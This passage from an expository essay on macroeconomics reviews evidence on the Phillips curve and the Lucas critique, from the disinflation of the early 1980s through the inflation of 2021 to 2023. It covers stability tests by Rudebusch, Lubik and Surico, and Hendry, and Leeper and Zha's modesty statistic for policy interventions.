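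With expected inflation held fixed, one more percentage point of unemployment lowers inflation in that quarter by only 0.0062 points. The total effect is larger because unemployment tends to last, firms look ahead when they set prices, and rents respond about four times as strongly as other prices. Together, these estimates imply that an extra point of unemployment lowers annual inflation by about a third of a point.

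By these estimates, the roughly 5-point rise in unemployment between 1979 and 1982 took only about 2 points off inflation, too little to explain the disinflation of the early 1980s. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from 10 percent in 1981 to 4 percent in 1986. Over the same five years, professional forecasters' long-run inflation expectations fell by about 4 points, and Hazell and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the disinflation to that change. The two effects happen to add up to the whole fall, but they cover different years, and the researchers think supply shocks also played an important part.

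Earlier economists had looked at the recession and the falling inflation and concluded that the curve was steep. But high unemployment had coincided with falling inflation expectations, and they attributed the effect of both to unemployment. Hazell and colleagues reproduced this mistake by leaving changes in national expectations in the data, which made the curve look about a hundred times steeper before 1990 than after. With those changes removed, it was only about twice as steep, and the difference was too uncertain to rule out no change.

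This supports the central part of Lucas's account, since a change of regime moved inflation by far more than the old relationship allowed. But it doesn't mean the Federal Reserve could have avoided the recession. Volcker let unemployment rise very high and kept his job, and the researchers suggest that this persuaded people he was serious, so the recession may have lowered inflation mostly by changing what people expected. The estimate also relies on a model to get from state prices to national ones, and on surveys of professional forecasters, whose expectations may differ from those of shopkeepers and union negotiators. The state data begin in 1978, so they can't show directly what moved the curve upward in the decade before.

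### Did anyone try to buy lower unemployment?

In the usual account, governments in the 1960s treated the Phillips curve as a lasting trade-off, chose higher inflation to reduce unemployment, and learned in the 1970s that the trade-off was temporary, as Friedman and Phelps had argued. Sargent's 1999 book presents this account alongside a less flattering one.

Sargent calls the familiar account of the breakdown the triumph of natural-rate theory. In this account, Samuelson and Solow taught that policymakers could exploit the trade-off. Within a decade policymakers tried to, and the curve shifted, bringing higher inflation at any given unemployment rate. Friedman, Phelps and Lucas worked out why, and their ideas spread from universities to central banks, which then aimed for low inflation.

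In the alternative account, which Sims and the economist Heetaik Chung had given earlier, policymakers never absorbed Lucas's argument. They kept re-estimating a Phillips curve from recent data and choosing the best point on it. As people came to expect inflation, each new estimate showed a smaller gain in jobs from higher inflation. Eventually the estimates showed no gain at all, so policymakers lowered inflation. Sargent calls this the vindication of econometric policy evaluation, because the method Lucas attacked led policymakers to the right answer without his argument.

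Sargent built a model in which a government behaves this way and gives more weight to recent years. The model produces sudden stabilizations like Volcker's, but they don't last. After a long period of low, steady inflation, small surprises again produce a trade-off in the recent data, as in Lucas's markets, and the government drifts back toward inflation. Sargent therefore hoped the triumph version was true, since policymakers who understood why the trade-off was an illusion would be less likely to fall for it again. The book leaves out oil shocks, so even a good match between the model and history would not show that beliefs alone were responsible.

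Both versions assume that somebody tried to exploit the curve. The historian of economics James Forder has challenged part of this. According to Vansteenberghe, Forder argued in 2014 that the idea of Samuelson and Solow as influential promoters of inflation was "a later invention", as was the belief that economists had generally accepted a stable menu. The warning in Samuelson and Solow's paper fits his reading. But Lucas wrote in 1976 that the case for sustained inflation, which he said rested entirely on simulations with the large models, was getting more serious attention than it had for decades. He was also attacking those models, so he had reason to overstate their influence.

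Forder's evidence concerns what economists believed, and governments may have let inflation rise for other reasons. Klein insisted that the inflation of the 1970s had not come from policy, or at least not from policies that his kind of model had recommended. In Lucas's model, the trade-off disappears once people expect higher inflation, whether the government wanted the inflation, tolerated it or failed to prevent it. But the lesson about forecasters depends on whether governments relied on the curve. If nobody was using it to set policy, the relationship failed in the 1970s without misleading a government.

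### The flat curve before 2020

After the 1980s the Phillips curve seemed to disappear. In the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment rose about as high as it had under Volcker, but inflation fell much less, which economists called the "missing disinflation." In the late 2010s unemployment dropped to levels last seen fifty years earlier and inflation barely rose, and economists began to write about missing inflation.

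One explanation is that a competent central bank makes the Phillips curve hard to see in the data. When a boom threatens to raise inflation, the bank raises interest rates to slow the economy, so neither unemployment nor inflation moves much. The remaining variation comes mostly from supply shocks, which push the two in the same direction. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro showed in 2020 that even in a model where the Phillips curve holds, an ordinary regression can find a relationship with the wrong sign.

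Expectations explain much of the rest. Long-run forecasts of inflation have been very stable since the late 1990s, so shifts in expectations no longer make the curve look steeper than it is. Hazell and colleagues found that the small slope they estimated accounts for inflation after 1990 quite well. In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2024), a survey for the Federal Reserve, Furlanetto and Lepetit concluded that the typical estimate of the slope is half as large for the years after 1990 as for the years before, though with wide uncertainty. They also concluded that the raw data greatly exaggerate the change.

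Stable inflation expectations result from policy, so a forecaster in 2019 who relied on the flat Phillips curve was also relying on people's confidence in the Federal Reserve, and that confidence was soon tested.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Consumer price inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, the highest since 1981. According to a QuantEcon lecture, it fell to 2.3 percent by April 2025, was 3.7 percent in September 2026, and had been above 2 percent in every month since February 2021. According to the same lecture, the closest precedent is the Korean War rather than the 1970s. During that war, inflation rose by about eight percentage points within a year and was back near 2 percent a year later.

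The inflation came down without a severe recession. Furlanetto and Lepetit note that long-run expectations had stayed fairly steady, unlike in the 1970s, which may be one reason the disinflation raised unemployment less than Volcker's did. Many economists added that the Phillips curve may be nonlinear. On this view, it is flat when many workers are unemployed and steep when few are, because employers then bid against one another for workers or run out of capacity. A central bank that starts from the steep part can lower inflation a lot with little rise in unemployment.

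Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed a curve of this shape in 2023, with a bend where there is one vacancy for every unemployed worker. Andrea Cerrato and Giulia Gitti compared American cities and found that the curve was three times as steep from March 2021 to August 2022 as it had been before the pandemic. Prices may also respond more readily when inflation is already high, because firms then revise their prices more often and people pay more attention to inflation.

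Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, doubted the evidence for a nonlinear curve. In the data for cities, the bend disappeared when they allowed for changes that affected every city at once. In the national data, it remained only if they measured expected inflation with professional forecasts. If people's own expectations rose more than the forecasters', as may have happened when food and energy became expensive, then the apparent bend reflects a change in beliefs. In an earlier paper, they had argued that the old flat curve still fits after 2020 and that supply shocks raised inflation largely by raising expectations. Hazell (2024) found this convincing. Chodorow-Reich (2024) accepted that supply shocks can drive expectations but doubted that they were the main cause of the inflation.

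Work since then has not settled the matter. Vansteenberghe's survey quotes Ricardo Reis, who concluded in 2026 that the bend is still there but smaller than first estimated. It also describes a 2026 study of eighteen euro-area countries by Faber and Züllig, which found a much steeper curve when labor is scarce but attributed most of the inflation after the pandemic to other causes. A 2026 article in Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued that the curve is steep when firms' own costs are used in place of unemployment or output. The usual curve can still be flat. Data on Belgian manufacturers suggest that firms readily pass higher costs on to prices, but that costs normally rise little in a boom. Costs can rise much faster after a large shock.

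The disagreement is mostly about whose expectations belong in the equation, the same problem that invalidated the tests of 1970. The answer matters for the next inflation. If the curve is steep when workers are scarce, a central bank that moves early can reduce inflation with little rise in unemployment. If the curve is flat and expectations caused most of the fall in inflation in 2022 and 2023, unemployment stayed low because people still believed that inflation would return to normal. A forecaster who expects the same result next time is assuming that people will still believe this.

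## How often does the Lucas critique show up in economic data?

Lucas's Keynesian critics checked whether the inflation equation had changed in the 1970s and mostly found that it hadn't. Later economists got similar results for other equations, and by the 1990s this had become a puzzle. The Federal Reserve had begun to set interest rates differently around 1980, so by Lucas's argument, equations fitted to earlier data should have shifted, but many of them seemed to hold.

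Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, presents both parts of the puzzle. The evidence that policy changed comes from estimates of the Taylor rule, which describes how a central bank sets its interest rate in response to inflation and the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. John Taylor estimated that the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. If inflation rose from 3 to 5 percent, the Fed would raise its rate by about 1.6 points under the first rule, making borrowing cheaper after allowing for inflation, and by about 3 points under the second, making it more expensive.

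The equations that seemed stable predict next quarter's output and inflation from the past few quarters of output, inflation and interest rates. Economists call these models backward-looking because they don't include expectations. Lucas had warned against such models, but central bank researchers still used them widely.

### Testing whether a relationship survives

Many of the tests rely on superexogeneity, a concept that Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in 1983. A policy variable, such as an interest rate, is superexogenous for an equation if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the government changes how it sets that variable. Economists need this stability when they use the equation to advise on policy.

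Suppose households cut the money they hold by 1 percent for each percentage point increase in the interest rate they expect next quarter. If half of any rise in the rate usually lasts into the next quarter, an economist will find that holdings fall by 0.5 percent for each percentage point increase in today's rate. If the central bank then changes its policy so that nine-tenths of any rise lasts, the measured effect should grow to 0.9 percent.

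A superexogeneity test looks for the effect Lucas described in two steps. The economist first fits an equation to the interest rate and finds a date when the rate's behavior changed, then checks whether the money demand equation changed too. If only the interest rate equation changed, the economist concludes that households were not forecasting the rate in the way Lucas supposed. Carlo Favero and David Hendry reached that conclusion about money demand in 1992.

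Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence for the critique, and numerous studies that they took to refute it for particular relationships. Their own test on British money demand gave the same result. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, found that the apparent support disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications.

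Farmer, in *Pourquoi les données rejettent-elles la critique de Lucas ?*, accepted these findings and looked for a theory that would explain them. Other economists doubted the tests. In the money example, a test has to detect a change from 0.5 to 0.9 in a few decades of noisy data. If the tests usually miss changes of that size, passing many of them is weak evidence that nothing changed.

### An economy in which Lucas is right

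Nobody knows the true equations behind real data, so researchers can't use it to check how well the tests work. Rudebusch instead simulated data from an economy in which people look ahead, so that the critique held by design, and counted how often a standard test detected it.

In Rudebusch's model economy, output and inflation depend partly on their past values and partly on expectations. He used three versions, which gave expected inflation a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 and past inflation the rest. The first two were broadly consistent with American data. The third was implausibly forward-looking, and he included it so that the effect Lucas described would have the best chance of showing up.

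Each artificial history ran for 120 quarters under a rule estimated from the Federal Reserve's early behavior and then for 120 quarters under a later rule. Rudebusch took three such pairs of rules from different studies. People in the model did not expect the change, but they recognized it immediately and expected the new rule to last. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to each history and applied the Chow test, which checks whether separate coefficients for the two halves fit better than a single set by more than chance would explain. He set the threshold so that the test would wrongly report a break in 5 percent of stable histories.

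The test found a break at a median rate of 6 percent, with 5,000 histories for every combination of model and rules. The highest rates were 15.8 percent for output and 13.4 percent for inflation. An economist with sixty years of data who knew the exact date of the policy change would usually have concluded that the equations were stable. The rates were highest in the middle version of the model. In the most forward-looking version they fell below 8 percent, because output and inflation returned to normal so quickly after a shock that the rule made little difference.

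The results depended most on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that response, from 0.09 to 0.2, the test found a break in the output equation in 45.4 percent of histories for one combination. The next highest rate was 22.4 percent. Rudebusch considered 0.2 fairly extreme given the usual estimates, but noted that many economists believe the true response is larger than estimates from the data.

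### What the test can miss

Tests may seldom find a break because the coefficients barely moved or because the data were too noisy to show that they had. Rudebusch thought the small size of the changes was the main reason. The average coefficients were similar under all six rules, and so were the predicted effects of a shock to inflation, output or interest rates. Tests of this kind had also found breaks in other models and in the Federal Reserve's own behavior.

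But a modest-looking change in coefficients can matter a great deal for policy. In the middle version, the coefficients on past inflation added up to 0.90 on average after one of the early rules and to 0.72 after one of the later ones. If an adviser used the fitted model to estimate how much extra inflation would result from holding output 1 percent above its sustainable level permanently, the answer would be about 2.6 points with data from the early rule and about 0.8 points with data from the later one. Both answers are wrong, because no steady rate of inflation can keep output above that level in the economy that produced the data. The adviser would be repeating the mistake behind the wage tests of 1970, and the Chow test would rarely detect the problem.

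Two of Rudebusch's simplifications also made breaks less likely. His method required the economy to be stable at all times. Two of the three early rules responded too weakly to inflation to keep it stable, so he raised their response to 1.1. He raised the response in the matching later rules by a similar proportion to preserve the contrast between the two periods.

Rudebusch also left out the constant terms, which set the average levels of output and inflation. If the Federal Reserve lowered its inflation target in the 1980s, the constant in the inflation equation would have shifted as people came to expect lower inflation. He called this an obvious effect of the critique, but it may have been the largest one, given how far inflation fell under Volcker.

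### Why other simulations find more

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, also simulated an economy in which the critique holds, but found large effects that the superexogeneity test could not detect in small samples. In *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, Lindé reported that the coefficients of a typical backward-looking model shifted considerably when the central bank changed its rule for money growth.

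Rudebusch objected that Lindé's type of model reproduces the ups and downs of real economies poorly, and that its central bank controlled the quantity of money, a doubtful description of American policy in much of the postwar period. He also thought the equations Lindé tested were too simple to be of much current interest. Both agree that standard tests often fail to detect the effects the critique predicts. They disagree about whether those undetected effects are large, which depends on which artificial economy is more like the real one.

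*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006; journal version 2010) shows that a change of policy can violate an assumption of the Chow test, which is that the unpredictable part of the data is equally large before and after the change. In the paper's simulations, the typical error of the fitted inflation equation fell from 1.55 points under the early policy rule to 0.65 under the later one, although nothing else in the economy had changed. Because the Chow test averages the two periods, it overstates the noise in the calmer later period and so understates how precisely the new coefficients are estimated.

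Lubik and Surico corrected the test by scaling the data from each period by that period's typical error. The share of tests that found a break rose from 9 to 45 percent for the inflation equation and from 3 to 17 percent for the output equation.

Lubik and Surico let the central bank respond weakly to inflation in the early period, as Taylor's estimate implies. If people come to expect higher inflation for no particular reason, and the central bank raises its interest rate by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more, and inflation does rise. Economists call such a regime indeterminate because more than one path of inflation is consistent with rational expectations. Lubik and Surico left these spontaneous changes of belief out of their main simulations, but the weak rule still made inflation more volatile and longer-lasting after ordinary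 shocks.

| | Rudebusch | Lubik and Surico |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters before and after the change | 120 and 120 | 82 and 61 |
| Rate rise per extra point of inflation, early rule | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Rate rise per extra point of inflation, later rule | 1.9 to 3.4 | 1.5 |
| What prices and spending depend on | Past and expected values | Expected values, not past ones |
| Size of unpredictable errors | Test assumes no change | Test allows a change |
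| Breaks found, output equation | 6 to 16 percent | 17 percent |
| Breaks found, inflation equation | 4 to 13 percent | 45 percent |

Both the correction and the weak early rule contribute to the difference. When Lubik and Surico kept the weak rule but used the ordinary Chow test, they detected breaks as rarely as Rudebusch did. When they used the corrected test but had the central bank respond firmly in both periods, with its response rising from 1.5 to 2.5, they found a break in the inflation equation 23 percent of the time.

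The case for a much larger effect therefore depends partly on how weakly the Federal Reserve responded to inflation before 1980, which is uncertain. Taylor estimated the response at 0.81, and Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated it at 0.86. But when Rudebusch estimated a slightly different form of the rule on data from 1966 to 1980, he got 1.46, with a wide margin of error.

Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary Chow test found no break in the output or inflation equation. The corrected test found a break in both, which they dated to 1983 for output and 1981 for inflation, shortly after a break in the interest rate equation in 1980. The dates fit a change of policy, but the test shows only that an equation changed. Smaller shocks may also have made the economy calmer. Lubik and Surico argue that smaller shocks alone could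 not explain why inflation also became less persistent, a drop that their simulated change of policy reproduces.

Even the corrected test missed the break in the inflation equation more than half the time in samples about as long as those economists usually have. With 150 quarters under each policy rule, it detected that break 78 percent of the time and the break in the output equation only 12 percent of the time. To provide that much data, a central bank would have to follow one rule for almost forty years and then another for just as long.

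### Forward-looking models that were less stable

Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions and expectations explicitly, so that the remaining parameters would not change when policy did. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether these models were more stable than the backward-looking ones they were meant to replace. They used American data from 1966 to 1997 and looked for a break in late 1979, when Volcker's policy began.

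The backward-looking model passed the stability test. If its equations had been stable, a change as large as the one Estrella and Fuhrer measured would have appeared by chance about 35 percent of the time. The simplest forward-looking model failed by a wide margin. A second version, which let shocks persist from one quarter to the next, did better, but if it had been stable, a change as large as the one in its coefficients would have appeared by chance only 0.15 percent of the time. That figure relies on a large-sample approximation, and when Estrella and Fuhrer allowed for the limited amount of data, it rose to 11 percent, which is too high to rule out stability.

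The simple model's failure came entirely from its constants. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the average levels of inflation and output differ before and after 1979, they could no longer reject stability in the rest of the model. But the model fitted so badly that its forecasts hardly moved from the long-run average. Its other coefficients explained almost nothing in either period, so a test had little chance of detecting a change in them.

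The backward-looking model also did less well when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming one. They found a break in 1983 that would have appeared by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The forward-looking models again did much worse. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that no model is strictly immune to policy changes and that economists should test each one before using it to give advice. A model that assumes rational expectations can be unstable because people form their expectations in some other way, or because the model misdescribes their preferences and constraints. Its "deep" parameters then absorb the error and change when circumstances do.

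### Shifts in averages

Hendry, one of the three economists who defined superexogeneity, agreed that economic forecasts often fail badly but doubted that the Lucas critique was the reason. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000), he broke forecasting errors down by source and concluded that persistent failure comes mainly from unexpected shifts in the average level to which a variable tends to return.

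In Sargent's example, inflation averages 2 percent and half of any departure from that average fades within a year, so a forecaster who sees 4 percent predicts 3 percent for the next year. If the average then rises to 6 percent, a forecaster still using the old model sees 6 percent and predicts 4, which is 2 points too low. The forecasts stay too low until somebody revises the model.

Now suppose average inflation stays at 2 percent but departures from it disappear completely within a year. The forecaster who sees 4 percent still predicts 3, which is a point too high on average, and after a year of zero inflation predicts 1, a point too low. These errors tend to cancel out, so the forecasts get less accurate without failing noticeably.

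Hendry showed how hard changes of the second type are to detect. He simulated two variables that affect each other over time, and halfway through a sample of 120 observations he changed the sign of three of the four coefficients linking them to their past values. The averages of both variables stayed the same. In 1,000 repetitions, no test found the break more than a quarter of the time, even though the tests used the correct date. Estimates from the whole sample mixed the two periods, so an adviser relying on them could have predicted the wrong direction for a policy's effect.

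Hendry concluded that a model can forecast badly after a shift in averages and still describe correctly how the economy responds to policy, so a failed forecast is not enough to reject it. He also concluded that sensible people may use forecasting rules that cope well with sudden shifts, such as expecting inflation to stay near its latest level. Such a rule produces different forecasts under a new policy, but the rule itself doesn't change, so the relationship an economist measures doesn't change either. Lucas's mechanism would then have little effect. After the 2008 recession, Castle, Clements and Hendry similarly blamed forecast failures on sudden breaks and called other possible causes, such as badly specified models, relatively benign.

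The evidence for shifts in averages is strong, but it doesn't rule out the Lucas critique. Hendry's simulation implies that the tests Ericsson and Irons relied on would miss many real changes in how people respond. A change of policy can also shift an average by changing what people expect. In Lucas's Phillips curve example, higher expected inflation shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. In Hendry's terms this is a shift in an average, even though Lucas's mechanism causes it. Hendry's argument is strongest when the shift has nothing to do with policy, as with a financial crisis.

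### How large the effect is

Economists on both sides accept Lucas's logic, which Rudebusch calls uncontested. The evidence on how large the effect is comes mostly from a single episode, the change in American monetary policy around 1980. In simulations of that change, the coefficients of ordinary backward-looking equations shifted. Standard tests usually miss shifts of that size, and better tests detect them up to about half the time in samples of realistic length. The effect is larger when the central bank's early rule is very weak or spending is more sensitive to interest rates.

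Most of these studies measure how often a test detects a change, not how wrong a policy forecast would be. A model can pass a stability test and still badly mispredict the effects of permanent inflation, or fail one because of a small change in a coefficient that matters little for the decision at hand. To judge the size of the problem for a particular decision, an economist would have to compare the model's forecast of the new policy's effects with what happened, and separate out the part of the error caused by people's changed expectations.

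The evidence also covers only policies that governments have tried. Rudebusch warned that a model could be roughly stable through past changes and still be unsuitable for studying a rule outside that experience. If the Federal Reserve announced a permanent inflation target of 10 percent, sixty years of stable coefficients under lower targets would be little evidence that the coefficients would stay stable under the new one.

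## How large must a policy change be before past relationships stop holding?

A permanent inflation target of 10 percent would clearly be a new policy regime, while a routine quarter-point rise in interest rates clearly isn't. Most decisions on which central banks want advice lie between these two. Rudebusch tested for breaks years after policy had changed, but an adviser has to judge beforehand whether a proposed action will make the estimated relationships fail. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha worked out a way to do this in *Modest policy interventions* (2003).

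Lucas had compared rules as if each would last forever. Leeper and Zha assumed instead that the regime occasionally changes at random and that people know this. People also know the possible regimes and how long each usually lasts, but they can't see which one is in force. They infer it from what the central bank does, using Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

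### How people infer the regime

In the model, the central bank sets the growth of the money supply. Money grows by about 3 percent a year under a low-growth regime, which lasts 30 years on average, and by about 13 percent under a high-growth regime, which lasts 10 years on average. Growth in any month depends on growth in the month before and on a random surprise, typically 0.15 percentage points.

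Suppose people are 98 percent sure that the low-growth regime is in force, and money has been growing at its usual 0.25 percent a month. The central bank then pushes growth up by 0.1 points, two-thirds of a typical surprise, so people see growth of 0.35 percent. They would have expected 0.25 percent under the low-growth regime and about 0.30 percent under the high-growth one. The figure is therefore only 0.84 times as likely under the low-growth regime as under the other, and Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

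new odds of the low-growth regime = old odds × 0.84

After allowing for the small chance that the regime changed during the month, people are still about 97 percent sure of the old one. But if the central bank repeats the push every month, each month's figure again multiplies the odds of the old regime by roughly 0.8. With the model's numbers, and no other surprises, people are about 70 percent sure of the old regime after a year. In the seventeenth month they begin to think the new regime is more likely. After four years they are only 4 percent sure of the old one, although no single month's figure was unusual.

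### Direct effects and expectations-formation effects

Leeper and Zha split the effect of a policy action into two parts. The direct effect is what the action would do if people's beliefs about the policy regime stayed the same, and an ordinary model estimated under the old regime predicts it. The expectations-formation effect arises because people revise those beliefs, and Lucas said economists were missing it. When this second effect is small, an adviser can rely on the ordinary model.

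In this model the two effects push output in opposite directions. Extra money raises spending, and because firms find it costly to change prices, they sell more for a while. But if firms come to expect money to keep growing fast, they raise their prices in advance, and the same amount of money buys fewer goods.

An adviser usually can't calculate the expectations-formation effect, but can calculate a warning sign for it:

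modesty statistic = direct effect of the planned action ÷ standard deviation of the direct effects of ordinary policy surprises over the same period

Under the old regime, random surprises alone would produce a value beyond 2 in either direction only about 5 percent of the time. If the absolute value is well below 2, the results look normal and people have little reason to revise their beliefs. Leeper and Zha call such an action a modest intervention. An absolute value near or above 2 is a warning that people may revise their beliefs.

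The statistic is sensitive to persistence because random surprises partly cancel out. If every push had the same lasting effect on prices, 48 monthly pushes of two-thirds of a standard deviation would add up to 32 standard deviations. Random surprises over the same period would typically add up to about 7, the square root of 48, so the ratio would be about 4.6. The model gives 4.53 for prices.

### What the simulations found

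Leeper and Zha tried several kinds of policy intervention and measured the results after four years, a typical horizon for the Federal Reserve's forecasts. The table gives both parts of the effect in standard deviations of the usual direct effect, so the "direct effect" columns also give the modesty statistics.

| Monthly push to money growth | Possible regimes (money growth a year) | Direct effect, prices | Direct effect, output | Expectations-formation effect, output |
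|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 4.53 | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 standard deviations for 4 months | 3% and 13% | 5.34 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 1/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 2.07 | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 6.4% and 9.4% | 4.54 | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first case, an adviser using the ordinary model would forecast output several percent higher than it would be without the policy change. Output would actually stay about where it started, because the change in beliefs lowers it by nearly 4 percent and cancels the direct effect.

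The second case applies the same total push over four months. By the fourth month, money is growing by almost 4 percent a month, and people are nearly certain that the regime has changed. But once the pushes stop, money growth falls back faster than it would under the high-growth regime, and within two months people are nearly certain that the old regime is back. After four years, the expectations-formation effect on both output and prices is almost zero. Forecasts for the first few months would still be badly wrong, because firms raise prices while they believe in the new regime. The ordinary model is therefore reliable here over the next several years but not over the next quarter.

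This result shows that a small departure that continues for years damages a forecast more than a huge one that ends quickly. Similarly, a thief who finds Fort Knox unguarded for one night might assume the guards are ill, whereas one guard fewer every night for four years would look like a new rule. Size still matters among persistent actions. Halving the sustained push, as in the third case, cuts the expectations-formation effect on output by about four-fifths.

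People's beliefs also depend on which other regimes they think are possible. When Leeper and Zha repeated the first case with a high-growth regime that lasted only one year on average, people still gave the old regime a probability of 0.38 after four years, and the effect on output shrank from −3.50 to −1.20. This is because a regime that rarely lasts more than one or two years is an unlikely explanation for four years of fast money growth.

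The last row of the table uses regimes that are closer together. Leeper and Zha based them loosely on American data, treating 1972 to 1982 as the high-growth period and the other years since 1959 as the low-growth one. The same sustained push now hardly affects beliefs, and the expectations-formation effect almost disappears. The direct effects are as large as before, with prices 19 percent higher and output 4 percent higher than they would have been without the push. Even if people changed their beliefs, their behavior wouldn't change much, because the two regimes lead to similar expectations.

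The distance between the possible regimes therefore matters as much as the action, and is harder to measure. The growth rates of 6.4 and 9.4 percent are Leeper and Zha's rough estimates from the money data. Hazell and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the disinflation of the early 1980s to falling long-run inflation expectations, which suggests that Americans saw a bigger difference between regimes than the gap between those two rates.

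### Decisions at the Federal Reserve

To apply the idea to real decisions, Leeper and Zha estimated a model of the US economy from monthly data for 1959 to 1998. It covers output, consumer prices, unemployment, the money supply, commodity prices and the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls. In this model, a push is the part of an interest rate decision that the Federal Reserve's usual response to economic conditions doesn't explain.

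Leeper and Zha calculated what it would take to hold the federal funds rate at its September 1990 level of 8.20 percent for four years. The Federal Reserve would normally have lowered the rate as conditions changed, so keeping it fixed required increasingly large departures from its usual behavior, averaging more than two standard deviations in the fourth year. The modesty statistic was −7.09 for output and 6.69 for unemployment, so the model's forecast for this policy was of little use.

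Central banks often published forecasts of this kind, assuming that interest rates would stay constant. Adolfson, Laséen and colleagues (2005), in *Are Constant Interest Rate Forecasts Modest Policy Interventions?*, applied a similar test to the euro area. They found that the assumption was not a modest intervention between late 1998 and 2002, and concluded that inflation-targeting central banks shouldn't use such forecasts to communicate with the public.

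The options the Federal Reserve actually faced were much less extreme. At its meeting in October 1990, some officials worried about recession and others about inflation. Leeper and Zha compared the interest rate's actual path, which fell to 6.91 percent by January, with a tighter one that rose to 8.95 percent. Both were modest, with no statistic larger than 1.49, yet they led to quite different forecasts. The tighter path raised the probability that output would shrink in 1991 from 27 to 53 percent, and the probability that inflation would stay below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993 from 36 to 57 percent. So an action can be too small to change people's beliefs about the regime and still change the forecast considerably.

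Leeper and Zha found the same for early 1994, when the Federal Reserve raised the rate by about a percentage point to head off inflation. They concluded that an ordinary model can reliably forecast the effects of many of the decisions the Federal Reserve routinely considers.

Part of their case is that the estimated effects of interest rate changes were similar in four overlapping sample periods, only some of which included the Volcker years. They took this to mean either that the United States had stayed in one regime since 1959 or that its regimes had been too similar to tell apart. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the stability tests in Rudebusch's simulations seldom detected a real change.

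Economists still use the test. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the best path for the federal funds rate over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. One version of the calculation assumed that every change would surprise the public. It required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they said made the assumption less credible.

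*Decision synthesis in monetary policy* (2024) presents a method that gives little weight to large interventions, and describes this as circumventing the Lucas critique. The method does this by largely leaving out the policies to which the critique applies most, so it has little to offer a government that is considering a large change.

*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes the standard defense against the critique, which is to consider only interventions that are small relative to typical disturbances. This rule of thumb is looser than the theory behind it, and it doesn't account for how long an intervention lasts. In Leeper and Zha's simulations, a push smaller than a typical monthly disturbance did the most damage because it lasted for four years.

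### When the statistic misleads

A large modesty statistic doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In the simulations with similar regimes, the statistic for output was above 3 while the expectations-formation effect was close to zero. In the four-month case, the statistic for prices was 5.34 while the effect on prices through beliefs was 0.04. Leeper and Zha describe a large value as necessary but not sufficient for the Lucas critique to matter in practice.

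Even "necessary" depends on people being confident about the current regime. The working-paper version of *Modest Policy Interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2002) includes a case in which people start out 98 percent sure that the high-growth regime is in force, while the adviser believes it is the low-growth one. The central bank then gives a tiny push of 0.2 standard deviations for 48 months. The statistic for output is 1.04, which looks safe, but the expectations-formation effect is −2.01 because people slowly change their minds about the regime, which the adviser's model leaves out.

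Leeper and Zha suggested checking for this by applying the statistic to past surprises. For the four years to January 1994, they got −1.96 for output, −1.76 for prices and 1.94 for unemployment. In the working paper, they call this a warning that people may have begun to believe in a new, tighter regime. They argue that the forecasts for 1994 were reliable anyway, partly because the large values came from a few big surprises that followed no clear pattern. In the 2003 article, the check appears only in a footnote, which reports no warning signal. But the output value of −1.96 does not fit the article's own definition of a modest intervention, which is one whose statistic is not close to 2.

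The simulations also assume that people know every regime that could occur. In the simulation with regimes of 6.4 and 9.4 percent money growth a year, people kept believing in the slower regime when the central bank pushed growth to about 13 percent. Money growth in the faster regime tends to return to 9.4 percent, so sustained growth of 13 percent fitted that regime even worse. Real people might well have concluded that something new was happening. Leeper and Zha note that if a third regime resembled the central bank's actions, beliefs would switch to it. But the statistic only compares an action with past variation under one regime, so it can't be used to predict what people would do under a regime nobody has seen.

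In the interview *Eric Leeper*, Haltom (2015) asked Leeper how far policymakers can depart from their usual behavior before people's beliefs change. Leeper replied, "Unfortunately, I don't think we know a lot." He thought economists had reacted to Lucas either by giving up on policy analysis or by trusting their newer models too much, and that few had studied which parts of a model stay reliable after a given policy action.

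### Announcements

People in Leeper and Zha's model learn only by watching what the central bank does, so their beliefs take time to change. But Lucas's example of a temporary income-tax surcharge showed that an announced change can alter behavior at once, even if the change is small and brief. Leeper and Zha acknowledge in their working paper that a credible announcement of a new regime could have a large expectations-formation effect and a small direct effect, but they don't examine this case.

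That omission became more important as central banks began to publish their plans. Laséen and Svensson (2009), in *Anticipated Alternative Instrument-Rate Paths in Policy Simulations*, pointed out that Leeper and Zha's method describes a central bank that keeps its plans secret or that nobody believes. They also noted that the surprises in practical forecasts are often large and all in the same direction, so they aren't modest. They used the main model of Sweden's central bank to simulate an interest rate 0.25 percentage points higher for a year. Output and inflation changed more when people knew the plan in advance than when each quarter's rate surprised them. In a model without expectations, the effects were the same in both cases.

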